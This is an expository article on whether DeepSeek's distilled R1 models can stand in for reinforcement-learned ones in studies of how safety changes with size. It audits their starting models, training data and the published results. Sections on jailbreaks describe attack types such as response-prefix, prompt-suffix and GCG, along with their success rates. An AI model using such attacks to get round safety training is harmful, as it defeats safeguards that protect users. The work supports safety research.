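# Distilled reasoning models as stand-ins for reinforcement-learned ones in studies of how safety changes with size

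## Why safety studies use distilled models in place of reinforcement learning at every size

The R1-Distill models are six open-weight language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside its much larger DeepSeek-R1. They range in size from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (written 1.5B and 70B), the adjustable numbers inside a model. DeepSeek made them by further training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 example answers, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1. This is a form of distillation in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate text from a stronger one (the teacher).

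Safety researchers often compare the six distilled models as a series that should differ only in size, to see how the frequency of harmful answers changes with size. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested all six along with R1 and concluded that safety improves as reasoning models grow. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason, but used none to make the distilled models. A trend across the distilled models may or may not carry over to models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

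### What the studies measure

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal, so researchers have to decide which part of the response to judge.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training, for instance by framing the request as role-play or claiming that the safety rules no longer apply. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised by a jailbreak, that get an unsafe response. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each response as safe or unsafe.

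Some papers report the rate of safe responses instead of the attack success rate. Jiang and colleagues use Safe@1, for which they sample several responses to each request, score each response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and average the scores. With the same prompts and the same yes-or-no judge, Safe@1 equals one minus the attack success rate.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's own safety tests, which sorted responses into unsafe answers, flat rejections, and safe answers that engage with the question and warn the user. When DeepSeek combined the same test questions with jailbreak texts from a collection of 2,232, the unsafe share of R1's responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, and the share of rejections fell from 5.6% to 1.9%. With the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, the unsafe share under jailbreak was 4.3%. The downloadable weights don't include that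 filter, and a study of how safety changes with size is about the model alone.

### Why size matters

Small models are cheap to train, probe and repair, so researchers do much of their work on them and hope the results hold for larger ones. A weakness in a 7B model may shrink at 70B without special effort if safety improves with size, but if safety declines, tests on small models will make larger ones seem safer than they are.

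Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, offers a measurable way to describe how safety changes with size. Let N be a model's capability, which parameter count can approximate, and let B(N) be the effort needed to bring a given risk under a fixed limit, such as the amount of safety training that gets the attack success rate below 10%. Suppose B(N) = a·N^α. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the required effort takes up a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and eventually exceeds it when α is above 1. The exponent can differ between risks and between training methods, so a figure for one method may not apply to another.

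Safety measurements on ordinary chat models show no consistent trend with size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports an attack success rate that falls steeply with size across twelve models. Wrapping a request in a jailbreak multiplied the odds of success by between 5.7 and 18.1 for each model, with no large difference between small and large ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found roughly the reverse trend with size in Google's Gemma-3 family, where the rate of unsafe responses was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The larger models tended to add an ethical preface and then supply the harmful content in full. Canale reviews an earlier comparison of models from 7B to 70B that found no relation between size and jailbreak robustness within families. These results give little basis for guessing how safety changes with size in reasoning models, so it has to be measured.

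### Two ways to make a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. DeepSeek used it to make R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, starting from a base model that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and produced 16 attempts at each.
2. A program checked every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0; for code it ran a set of tests. A further reward went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.
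3. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the parameters made the better-than-average attempts more probable and the others less so, within limits on how far the model could move at once.

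Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and leave the formatting reward aside. The average reward is 0.25, each right attempt scores about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, there is nothing to prefer and the question teaches the model nothing. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps for R1-Zero, which comes to some 5.3 million attempts. No part of the reward concerned safety. (R1 itself went through further stages, some of them with other rewards.)

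DeepSeek's distillation method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains the student model to make given example answers more probable, so the student doesn't need to attempt the questions itself. Each example consists of a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in an example, the student assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the student gave to the correct one.

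DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or around 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained each student on the full set two or three times. Before training, DeepSeek kept only the reasoning examples with correct answers, but it did not check or reward the students' own output during training. *DeepSeek-R1* says the students had no reinforcement learning stage, although adding one "could substantially boost model performance", and leaves that step to other researchers.

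Terms vary a little between papers. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, list three ways to produce a reasoning model: SFT on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger teacher. The R1-Distill models fit both the first and third categories, since they were trained with SFT, mostly on traces from R1.

### The ideal experiment and its substitute

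A study of how safety changes with size in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning would start from the base models of a single family with many sizes. It would train each one with the same RLVR recipe, including the same questions, rewards and settings, then test each on the same harmful prompts with the same judge. Canale asks for at least five sizes spread over two orders of magnitude, with the same data and recipe throughout, because otherwise researchers can't tell an effect of size from an effect of the recipe. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family nearly meets these requirements, with seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B and a base model at each, though the sizes differ somewhat in architecture and pretraining.

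*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers part of this experiment. It applied reinforcement learning across the Qwen2.5 series from 0.5B to 72B, but studied mathematical reasoning rather than safety. It found that larger models were consistently more efficient at turning data and computing power into better scores. This complicates even a safety study that uses reinforcement learning at every size, because the same amount of training will not improve all the models equally.

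Distillation lets researchers train models of every size on text from one teacher. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had the 235B model Qwen3 answer a fixed set of prompts, then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on the answers. To study accuracy for a given amount of computing, they tested the students on 18 benchmarks of general and mathematical ability. DeepSeek's six students also share a teacher, but they come from two model families and more than one kind of starting model.

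Safety researchers mostly use DeepSeek's distilled models. The weights are free to download, and the models come in six sizes, enough to plot how safety changes with size. Their reasoning is visible, so researchers can judge the trace as well as the answer. Jiang and colleagues left OpenAI's o-series out of their study because OpenAI does not show users its models' reasoning. Testing the distilled models also takes little work. Jiang and colleagues' main test gave each model 560 prompts and required no training.

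Reinforcement learning takes more computation than distillation and would have to be repeated at every size. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, with 512 Nvidia H800 chips running for some 198 hours, and cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Making the datasets for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000 GPU hours, and the same examples served all six distilled models. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, far more than any of the distilled models, so its training cost is not a direct estimate of the cost at their sizes. But it uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, so its computation per token is in the same range as an ordinary 32B model's. DeepSeek did train one 32B model by reinforcement learning, to compare with the distilled model of that size. The run took over 10,000 steps, which at 512 attempts a step is more than five million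 attempts for a single size.

Reinforcement learning was also unreliable for DeepSeek at small sizes. In early trials, a 7B model and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve on competition mathematics, and they fell into repetition as their responses grew longer. A later run on a 7B model specialised in mathematics succeeded after about 10,000 updates. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is "economical and effective" for small models, and recommended that anyone testing reinforcement learning from scratch use sufficiently large ones.

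The distilled DeepSeek series became a standard subject of safety research soon after its release. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the full series on a Chinese safety benchmark within about two months. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) proposes a method for making reasoning models safer and tests it on DeepSeek and other models up to 32B. It reports that the larger models were safer even before the method was applied, "likely due to their superior reasoning capabilities". That explanation may be right, but comparing finished models is not enough to establish it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two released reasoning models may differ in several respects at once, including the training signal and the style of reasoning.

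### The question

Distilled models are a sound substitute for studying how safety changes with size if they show the same trend as models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, even if they are less safe at every size. Matching at one size, say 32B, is not enough, because the two kinds of model might still diverge at smaller and larger sizes.

A distilled model can differ in three ways from the reinforcement-learned model it stands in for. The two may start from different models, and a starting model may have learned to refuse harmful requests before any reasoning training began. Every distilled model also copies text from a teacher, which plays no part when a model learns from its own attempts. Finally, the training methods differ, since distillation uses imitation and reinforcement learning uses reward.

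## Check what each distilled model was built from

The names of the R1-Distill models give each student's family and size but little of its history. For example, the student in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began as a mathematics model, which the name doesn't indicate. The appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* give most of the missing details and show that the six students differ in more than size.

### Starting models and learning rates

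DeepSeek made some of its distilled models from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Instruction-tuned models have had that training, and their names usually end in "Instruct".

| Student | Starting model | Kind of starting model | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Plain, specialised in mathematics | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
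| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain, specialised in mathematics | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain, general | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Plain, general | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Plain, general | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Of the five steps up in size in the R1-Distill series, only two, from 1.5B to 7B and from 14B to 32B, keep both the model family and the kind of starting model. The step from 7B to 8B switches from Qwen to Llama and drops the specialisation in mathematics. The step from 8B to 14B switches back to Qwen, and the step from 32B to 70B switches to Llama again and introduces instruction tuning. Leaving out the two Llama models doesn't solve the problem, because the Qwen models switch from mathematical to general starting models between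 7B and 14B.

The 70B student is the only one whose starting model had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek chose that model, Llama-3.3, because it reasoned slightly better than Llama-3.1. In a safety study, the largest student therefore differs from the smaller ones in prior training as well as size.

The learning rate falls with size within each family, by a factor of five between the smallest and largest students. Developers commonly use lower rates for larger models to keep training stable. But a lower rate also tends to preserve more of the starting model's behaviour, and the 70B student had the lowest rate of the six. If it refuses more than the others, its size, its earlier instruction tuning and its lower learning rate are all possible reasons. DeepSeek didn't train any student at more than one learning rate, so readers can't tell from its paper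 how much each factor contributes.

DeepSeek's table lists all six starting models under the heading "Base Model", including the instruction-tuned one used for the 70B. This is confusing because "base" here means only the model that training started from, whereas many other papers use it for a model without instruction tuning.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, by researchers at China Unicom, makes the opposite mistake about starting models. The study set out to measure safety before and after distillation, and it named an Instruct model as the starting point of all six students, which is correct only for the 70B. The largest reported loss was at 14B, where accuracy on multiple-choice questions about risky content was 91.6% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 81.9% for the student. That student was not built from the Instruct model, so the gap of 9.8 percentage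 points combines the effect of distillation with the effect of instruction tuning that the student never had.

The same problem affects the gains. The 8B student scored 76.5% against 69.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers suggested that Chinese material in DeepSeek's examples had made up for a lack of Chinese in Llama's pretraining. Testing that idea would require the score of the plain Llama-3.1-8B, which they did not measure.

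Only the 70B pair is a before-and-after comparison, and its results are mixed. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, while the share of harmful answers to a separate set of risky questions also fell, from 6.9% to 3.5%. A user can still compare the Instruct and distilled models in the other five pairs to decide which to deploy, but those comparisons can't show what distillation changed.

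### The training examples

All six students shared a dataset of 804,745 examples. Multiplying the number of examples in each domain by their average length gives each domain's share of the text.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Total tokens (millions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 2,409 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 1,570 | 36.4% |
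| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 50 | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 28 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 252 | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 4,310 | 100% |

The general examples include creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. They are the part of the dataset most similar to safety-test prompts, which usually ask for advice, explanations or stories. They make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because a typical general example is less than a quarter as long as a mathematical one. The share of tokens is the better measure of each category's influence on training, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token. Mathematics and code together make up 92% of the tokens.

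DeepSeek doesn't list safety as a domain. If the dataset contains refusals of harmful requests, they are probably among the general examples and so within that 6%.

Nearly all the examples in the distillation dataset are a single question and answer. DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1, which was trained on the same data, in longer conversations. A jailbreak that works over several turns therefore tests the students on something they rarely saw in distillation. The general questions are mostly in Chinese and English, so a test in another language measures how far the training carries over to that language as well as how safe the model is.

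### The same data for every size

Using the same dataset for every student is a strength in one respect, since no student had different questions or better answers than another. But the amount of training relative to model size falls greatly as the students get larger. One pass through a dataset of 4.31 billion tokens supplies 2.9 tokens per parameter at 1.5B, 0.62 at 7B, 0.54 at 8B, 0.31 at 14B, 0.13 at 32B and 0.06 at 70B. The smallest student had about 47 times as much text per parameter as the largest.

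DeepSeek doesn't say whether each student had two or three passes through the data, and a third pass adds 50% more training. With 64 examples in each update, one pass takes about 12,600 updates, so each run took about 25,000 or 38,000.

Tokens per parameter don't directly measure how much a model's behaviour changed. Larger models often learn more from each example, so the 70B student may have taken up the teacher's style as fully as the 1.5B did. But "the same training" can mean the same number of examples, which is what DeepSeek used, or the same number of tokens per parameter. Matching the 1.5B student's tokens per parameter would have required about 200 billion tokens for the 70B, or some 38 million examples of the same average length. Neither design is correct in general, but they could produce different safety trends, so a study should report which it used.

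### Where the data leave DeepSeek's pipeline

DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, and the students' data come from the middle of the process. The stages ran in this order:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand long reasoning examples. It had taken these from the output of R1-Zero and rewritten them in a more readable, conversational style.
2. The first reinforcement learning stage used the same process as R1-Zero's training, with an added reward for reasoning that stayed in one language.
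3. DeepSeek took the resulting checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at that point in training, and sampled several responses to each reasoning question. It kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds.
4. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined dataset.
5. A second reinforcement learning stage used the same kind of correctness rewards for reasoning questions. For general questions it used reward models, which are models trained to score responses, with one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The result was R1.

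DeepSeek trained the students on the dataset from step 3. This was their version of step 4, with a different starting model, and they had no equivalent of step 5. Their training is therefore closest to that of the unfinished model at the end of step 4. When a study finds a student less safe than R1, the two models differ in size, in starting model, and in whether they went through step 5, the only stage that DeepSeek aimed at safety.

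That stage was substantial. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), the safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reinforcement learning itself included 12,000 questions on harmlessness, and that the reward model scored the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. DeepSeek also reports that the safety training made R1 decline certain questions on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, where it scored 63.7% instead of over 70%. This last stage clearly changed when R1 refuses, and the students had no such stage.

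For examples outside the reasoning domains, such as writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself, DeepSeek followed the procedure it had used for DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, and reused part of that model's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer. Examples with simple greetings had no chain of thought. The distilled models therefore learned to reason mostly from a checkpoint of R1, but much of what they learned about open-ended requests came from DeepSeek-V3 and its training data. Calling R1 their only teacher is a simplification, especially for the kind of request that safety tests use.

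DeepSeek filtered out wrong answers and reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters concern correctness and readability, so a correct, readable solution to a chemistry problem would pass even if it contained something hazardous.

### Who wrote the examples

DeepSeek's wording is inconsistent about which model generated the distillation data. The appendix on distillation describes the 800,000 samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", which suggests the finished model. The appendix on data says the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint after the first reinforcement learning stage. This matters because the finished R1 had been through safety training and the checkpoint had not.

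The checkpoint probably wrote this dataset, because DeepSeek used the dataset to train R1, so the finished R1 can't have written it. The appendix on distillation also refers readers to the appendix on data for how the dataset was made. The simplest explanation is that "DeepSeek-R1" there loosely means the whole project, including its intermediate models. DeepSeek could have generated a second set of answers with the finished model, but it mentions no such step. The examples themselves might settle the question. DeepSeek says it is releasing them to the public, but the paper has a placeholder where the web address should be.

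Other papers have repeated the looser description that DeepSeek-R1 generated the samples. One is by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who studied the 7B and 8B students and correctly identified both starting models.

If the finished R1 wrote the reasoning examples, the students may have picked up some of its caution by imitation. That would be a reason to expect safer students, though probably only slightly safer, since most of the text would still be solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The rest of the audit would not change. Whether or not the finished R1 wrote the examples, the starting models, the mix of domains and the number of tokens are the same, and the students themselves had no reinforcement learning.

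DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on distilled models brought large further gains in reasoning, but it chose to present only the versions without it. In a side experiment to test the reward for staying in one language, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same name as the released student. The results of that experiment don't describe the released model.

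Yamaguchi and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training for the students. But the reused DeepSeek-V3 data may well contain refusals, since it was used to train a chat model. Plain base models can also pick up refusals in pretraining, from other chat models' outputs that people posted online.

In the China Unicom tests, the five students with plain starting models declined between 59% and 63% of the risky questions, so they have some safety behaviour despite the missing safety training. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of that behaviour came from the general examples and how much from the starting models. For the 70B student, Meta's earlier instruction tuning is a third possible source.

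### Later distilled releases

In May 2025, DeepSeek released one more small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, together with an updated R1 called R1-0528. DeepSeek made the small model by training Qwen3 8B Base, a plain model from the next generation of Qwen, on chains of thought from R1-0528.

The newer 8B model doesn't add a new size to the series, because it has the same nominal size as an existing model. It differs from that model in its family, starting model and teacher. The new teacher was considerably stronger, scoring 91.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, against 79.8% for the original R1. If the newer 8B model turned out safer than the older one, that could be due to any of these differences, but not to size. Comparing the two models could show the combined effect of a newer teacher and a newer starting model at a fixed size, but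 separating those effects would require more models.

The name is also easy to misread. Qwen3 8B Base is a plain pretrained model, while Qwen3-8B, without "Base", is Alibaba's finished reasoning model. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B is also distilled. Its teacher, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through reinforcement learning, but the 8B went through none of the reinforcement learning stages. It learned partly from text the teacher generated and partly from the teacher's guidance on text the 8B generated. A study that compared Qwen3-8B, as its reinforcement-learned model, with a DeepSeek student would be comparing two distilled models.

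DeepSeek's later releases have been much larger. DeepSeek's website list of releases (DeepSeek, 2025), with entries up to 13 November 2026, includes no new series of small distilled models. The list gives only headlines, and the Qwen3 student was released under its teacher's heading, so another minor release could be missing. *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek presented as its new smaller model in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters. That is almost eight times the size of the largest R1-Distill model. The six students of January 2025 remain the only DeepSeek series suited to studying how safety changes with size.

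### Questions to ask of any distilled family

Other developers also release distilled reasoning models, and a researcher can ask the following questions about any model family before testing it. If the developer hasn't published an answer, the study should record that answer as unknown.

- Which exact model did each student start from? The answer should come from the developer's own documentation and include any suffix such as "Math", "Base" or "Instruct". If the kind of starting model changes along the ladder, the study should mark where.
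- Did every student get the same examples, the same number of passes and a comparable learning rate? If not, the differences may follow size closely enough to look like an effect of size.
- Which model wrote the examples, and at what stage of its own training? A teacher's published safety scores describe the finished model, which may not be the one that produced the data.
- How much of the text deals with open-ended or harmful requests? The count should be in tokens as well as examples. If the dataset is public, a search for refusals will show whether the students had any to imitate.
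- Did anyone train the model further after distillation? Hariri and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from supervised examples, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had reinforcement learning as well, a difference that the names barely hint at. China Unicom has released versions of the DeepSeek students with additional safety training, under the original names with "-Safe" at the end. Hariri and colleagues also list models that developers made by merging the parameters of several others, which have no single starting model.
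- Does the model have more than one mode? Some recent models can answer with or without a chain of thought. A ladder needs the same setting on every rung, along with the same prompt format and the same limit on the length of the response.
- If the study includes a reinforcement-learned model for comparison, did that model itself go through reinforcement learning, or only its teacher?

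## Read the size trends that have been published

Researchers disagree about whether the larger R1-Distill models are safer than the smaller ones. Jiang and colleagues reported in February 2025 that they are, but two later studies found the opposite. The three studies used different requests, attacks and scoring rules, and any of these choices can change the trend.

### Scores for the six students

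Jiang and colleagues treated the students as a ladder, a series of models of increasing size. They tested every student on two sets of English prompts. The first was StrongREJECT, 310 direct requests that violate usage policies. The second was a random sample of 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. The researchers used Meta's Llama-Guard to judge the responses.

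The main test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response. A second test sampled five responses to each prompt in subsets of 60 StrongREJECT requests and 50 WildJailbreak prompts. The table gives the Safe@1 scores, where higher is safer.

| Model | StrongREJECT, greedy | StrongREJECT, sampled | WildJailbreak, greedy | WildJailbreak, sampled |
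|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% | 24.7% | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4% | 35.3% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% | 58.7% | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| R1 (671B) | 84.7% | 93.7% | 62.8% | 72.4% |

The 70B student is safer than the 1.5B in all four columns, but the pattern between those sizes varies. On StrongREJECT with greedy decoding, the score rises by 36.1 points from the smallest student to the largest, and 27.4 of those points come between 1.5B and 8B. The 14B student scores slightly lower than the 8B. With sampling, the scores level off from 14B upward, rising only two points as size increases fivefold.

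On WildJailbreak with greedy decoding, the three smallest students score within a point of each other. The total rise across sizes is 18.4 points, and 10 of those points come at the last step, where the starting model also changes to an instruction-tuned one. A score near 50% on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences among the four smallest students could be due to chance. With sampling, the 32B student scores lower than the 14B.

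Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of requests for which all five sampled responses were safe. On StrongREJECT this share rose from 11.7% at 1.5B to 33.3% at 70B. The 70B student therefore gave at least one unsafe response to two thirds of the requests, which matters if a user can ask again. On WildJailbreak the share fell from 36% at 1.5B to 28% at 7B, then rose to 52% at 70B, with another dip at 32B.

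### Why R1 is not the top of the ladder

Jiang and colleagues describe safety as improving within one model family, from the 1.5B student up to R1. The StrongREJECT score rises 36.1 points from the 1.5B student to the 70B student and 65.5 points from the 1.5B student to R1, so 45% of the full rise comes from the step between the 70B student and R1.

That step changes much more than size. R1 is the finished teacher. It was built from a different starting model and went through a stage of reinforcement learning for safety that the students did not, so its high score on StrongREJECT can't be attributed to size alone.

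R1's size also depends on which parameters are counted. It has almost ten times as many in total as the 70B student, but the number it uses per token is close to the size of the 32B student, which scored 34 points lower on StrongREJECT.

R1 also differed from the students in how its scores changed between the two prompt sets. All six students, using greedy decoding, scored higher on the jailbreak prompts than on the direct requests, while R1 scored 22 points lower. The two sets contain different requests, so this doesn't mean that jailbreaks made the students safer. But it suggests R1 had learned to refuse plainly harmful requests in a way the students had not, which fits DeepSeek's own finding that jailbreaks greatly increased R1's unsafe responses.

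Including R1 distorts the two trends in opposite directions. On StrongREJECT, it makes the improvement with size look much larger. On WildJailbreak with greedy decoding, R1 scores below the 70B student, so safety appears to peak at 70B and then decline. The students' own scores are still rising at 70B on both tests. Researchers can plot R1 on the same chart for reference, but they should leave it out of any line fitted to the students' scores.

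### Two studies that found the opposite

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, making 4.6 million model calls. They used five sets of harmful requests, two of which included jailbreaks, with 56 techniques between them. They concluded that size and safety have no consistent relationship, but that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open-weight families, including R1-Distill. R1-Distill was also among the three most vulnerable families overall, along with Mistral-v0.3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

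Much of the evidence on size is limited. The study included only two sizes each of Llama-3.1, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS, so the trend in each of those families is a single comparison. Among the distilled models from January 2025, it tested the 7B, 14B, 32B and 70B but left out the 1.5B and the Llama 8B. It also grouped the distilled 8B from May 2025 with them, although that model has a newer teacher and a newer starting model. If the newer 8B is safer for those reasons, including it near the small end would make safety seem to fall with size.

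The missing 1.5B student matters too, because it had by far the lowest StrongREJECT score in the earlier study. Without it, the rise that Jiang and colleagues found with greedy decoding would be about half as large, at 18.9 points. Scores would still improve with size, so the choice of students can't fully explain the disagreement.

The attacks probably matter more. Li and colleagues tested each model with no added attack and then with four attacks, a weaker and a stronger version of each of two types. A prompt-suffix attack adds text to the end of the user's request. A response-prefix attack inserts text at the start of the model's response, so that the model continues from it. For each of the five sets of requests, the researchers took the model's highest attack success rate across these conditions, then averaged those five rates to get its overall score.

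This makes the overall score a measure of the worst case. For models that reasoned before answering, response-prefix attacks raised the average success rate by 34.6 points, while prompt-suffix attacks raised it by only 2.8. The maximum will therefore usually come from a response-prefix attack, which Jiang and colleagues did not use. A larger model could be better both at refusing requests and at continuing text someone else has started. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that distilled models follow prompts more closely and are therefore more vulnerable to the strongest response-prefix attack. They did not test whether this effect grows with size.

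The two studies used different sets of prompts under the name StrongREJECT. Jiang and colleagues used 310 direct requests, while Li and colleagues used 11,573 prompts that included 36 jailbreak methods. Comparing their StrongREJECT results would therefore mean comparing resistance to direct requests with resistance to jailbreaks.

The Huawei study charts most of its results for individual students, but its text gives figures for two of them. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, prompt-suffix attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against the 70B student and 7.9% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers attribute the difference to distillation. But DeepSeek built the student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the comparison also includes any difference between the two Llama releases, though that seems unlikely to explain a 50-point gap. Still, the China Unicom study, which used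 the correct starting model and different questions, found fewer harmful answers after distillation.

The other student with figures in the text is the 8B from May 2025. On SorryBench, a large set that includes 20 jailbreak methods, the stronger prompt-suffix attack succeeded 9.0% of the time and the stronger response-prefix attack 37.3%. Success rates differed about fourfold between the two types of attack, so a size trend measured with one attack may not hold for another.

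*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) is the second study to find a reversed trend. It reports that attack success in the DeepSeek series "generally increases with model size". For an automated attack called TAP-T, the rate rose from 36.9% to 52.8%. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* cites the same study as finding that the success rate of another attack, GCG, rose from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B.

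GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a prompt that works against that model. Fixed prompts measure how a model responds to attacks prepared in advance, while GCG measures how easily a search can find a weakness. The two measures can change differently with model size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* lists this as one possible reason why its own results showed larger models to be safer, since it tested ordinary chat models with fixed jailbreak templates.

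The range of sizes doesn't explain this reversal. The GCG figures stop at 32B, which excludes the instruction-tuned 70B, but the StrongREJECT scores from Jiang and colleagues rise even without that model, from 19.2% at 1.5B to 50.5% at 32B. Most plausibly, larger students are safer against direct requests but less safe against some optimised or response-prefix attacks. Confirming this would require running both kinds of test on the same students with the same judge.

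### Whether training matters more than size

Li and colleagues also concluded that a model's reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more for safety than its size or architecture. As an example of their evidence, the table gives attack success rates on SorryBench for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that reason before answering, under the stronger version of each attack.

| Model | Prompt-suffix attack | Response-prefix attack |
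|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original release | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 reasoning version | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Going from 8B to 32B raised the success rate by 6.5 points under the prompt-suffix attack and 2.7 points under the response-prefix attack. Replacing the original 30B model with its later version, which has the same number of parameters, lowered the rates by 14.8 and 19.8 points, respectively.

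The evidence suggests that differences in training can outweigh a fourfold difference in size. It doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because Alibaba may have changed the data, the reward and the amount of safety training together. The researchers acknowledge that safety data and methods are not directly comparable across families.

### Whether better reasoning makes larger students safer

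*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* tests the 7B, 8B and 32B students and two other 32B reasoning models, with and without SafeRemind, which inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. The paper attributes the larger models' higher safety to better reasoning.

The paper doesn't test this explanation. Its main comparison of reasoning ability covers only the 7B student, so it can't show whether safety and reasoning rise together. The paper also describes the two other 32B models, QwQ and AM-Thinking-v1, as already having high safety. They are the same size as the 32B student, so size can't explain the differences between them. Better reasoning and different training are both possible causes.

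The 7B and 8B students are a useful check because they are almost the same size. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the 8B had a safety score of 67% against 53% for the 7B. Better reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues tested both models on mathematics and coding and found no overall advantage for the 8B. The 7B solved 40.0% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 16.7% for the 8B, although these scores are imprecise because AIME has only 30 problems. The 7B was also ahead on grade-school mathematics, by 81.0% to 74.1%. The 8B was about three points ahead on another mathematics test, and the coding results were mixed.

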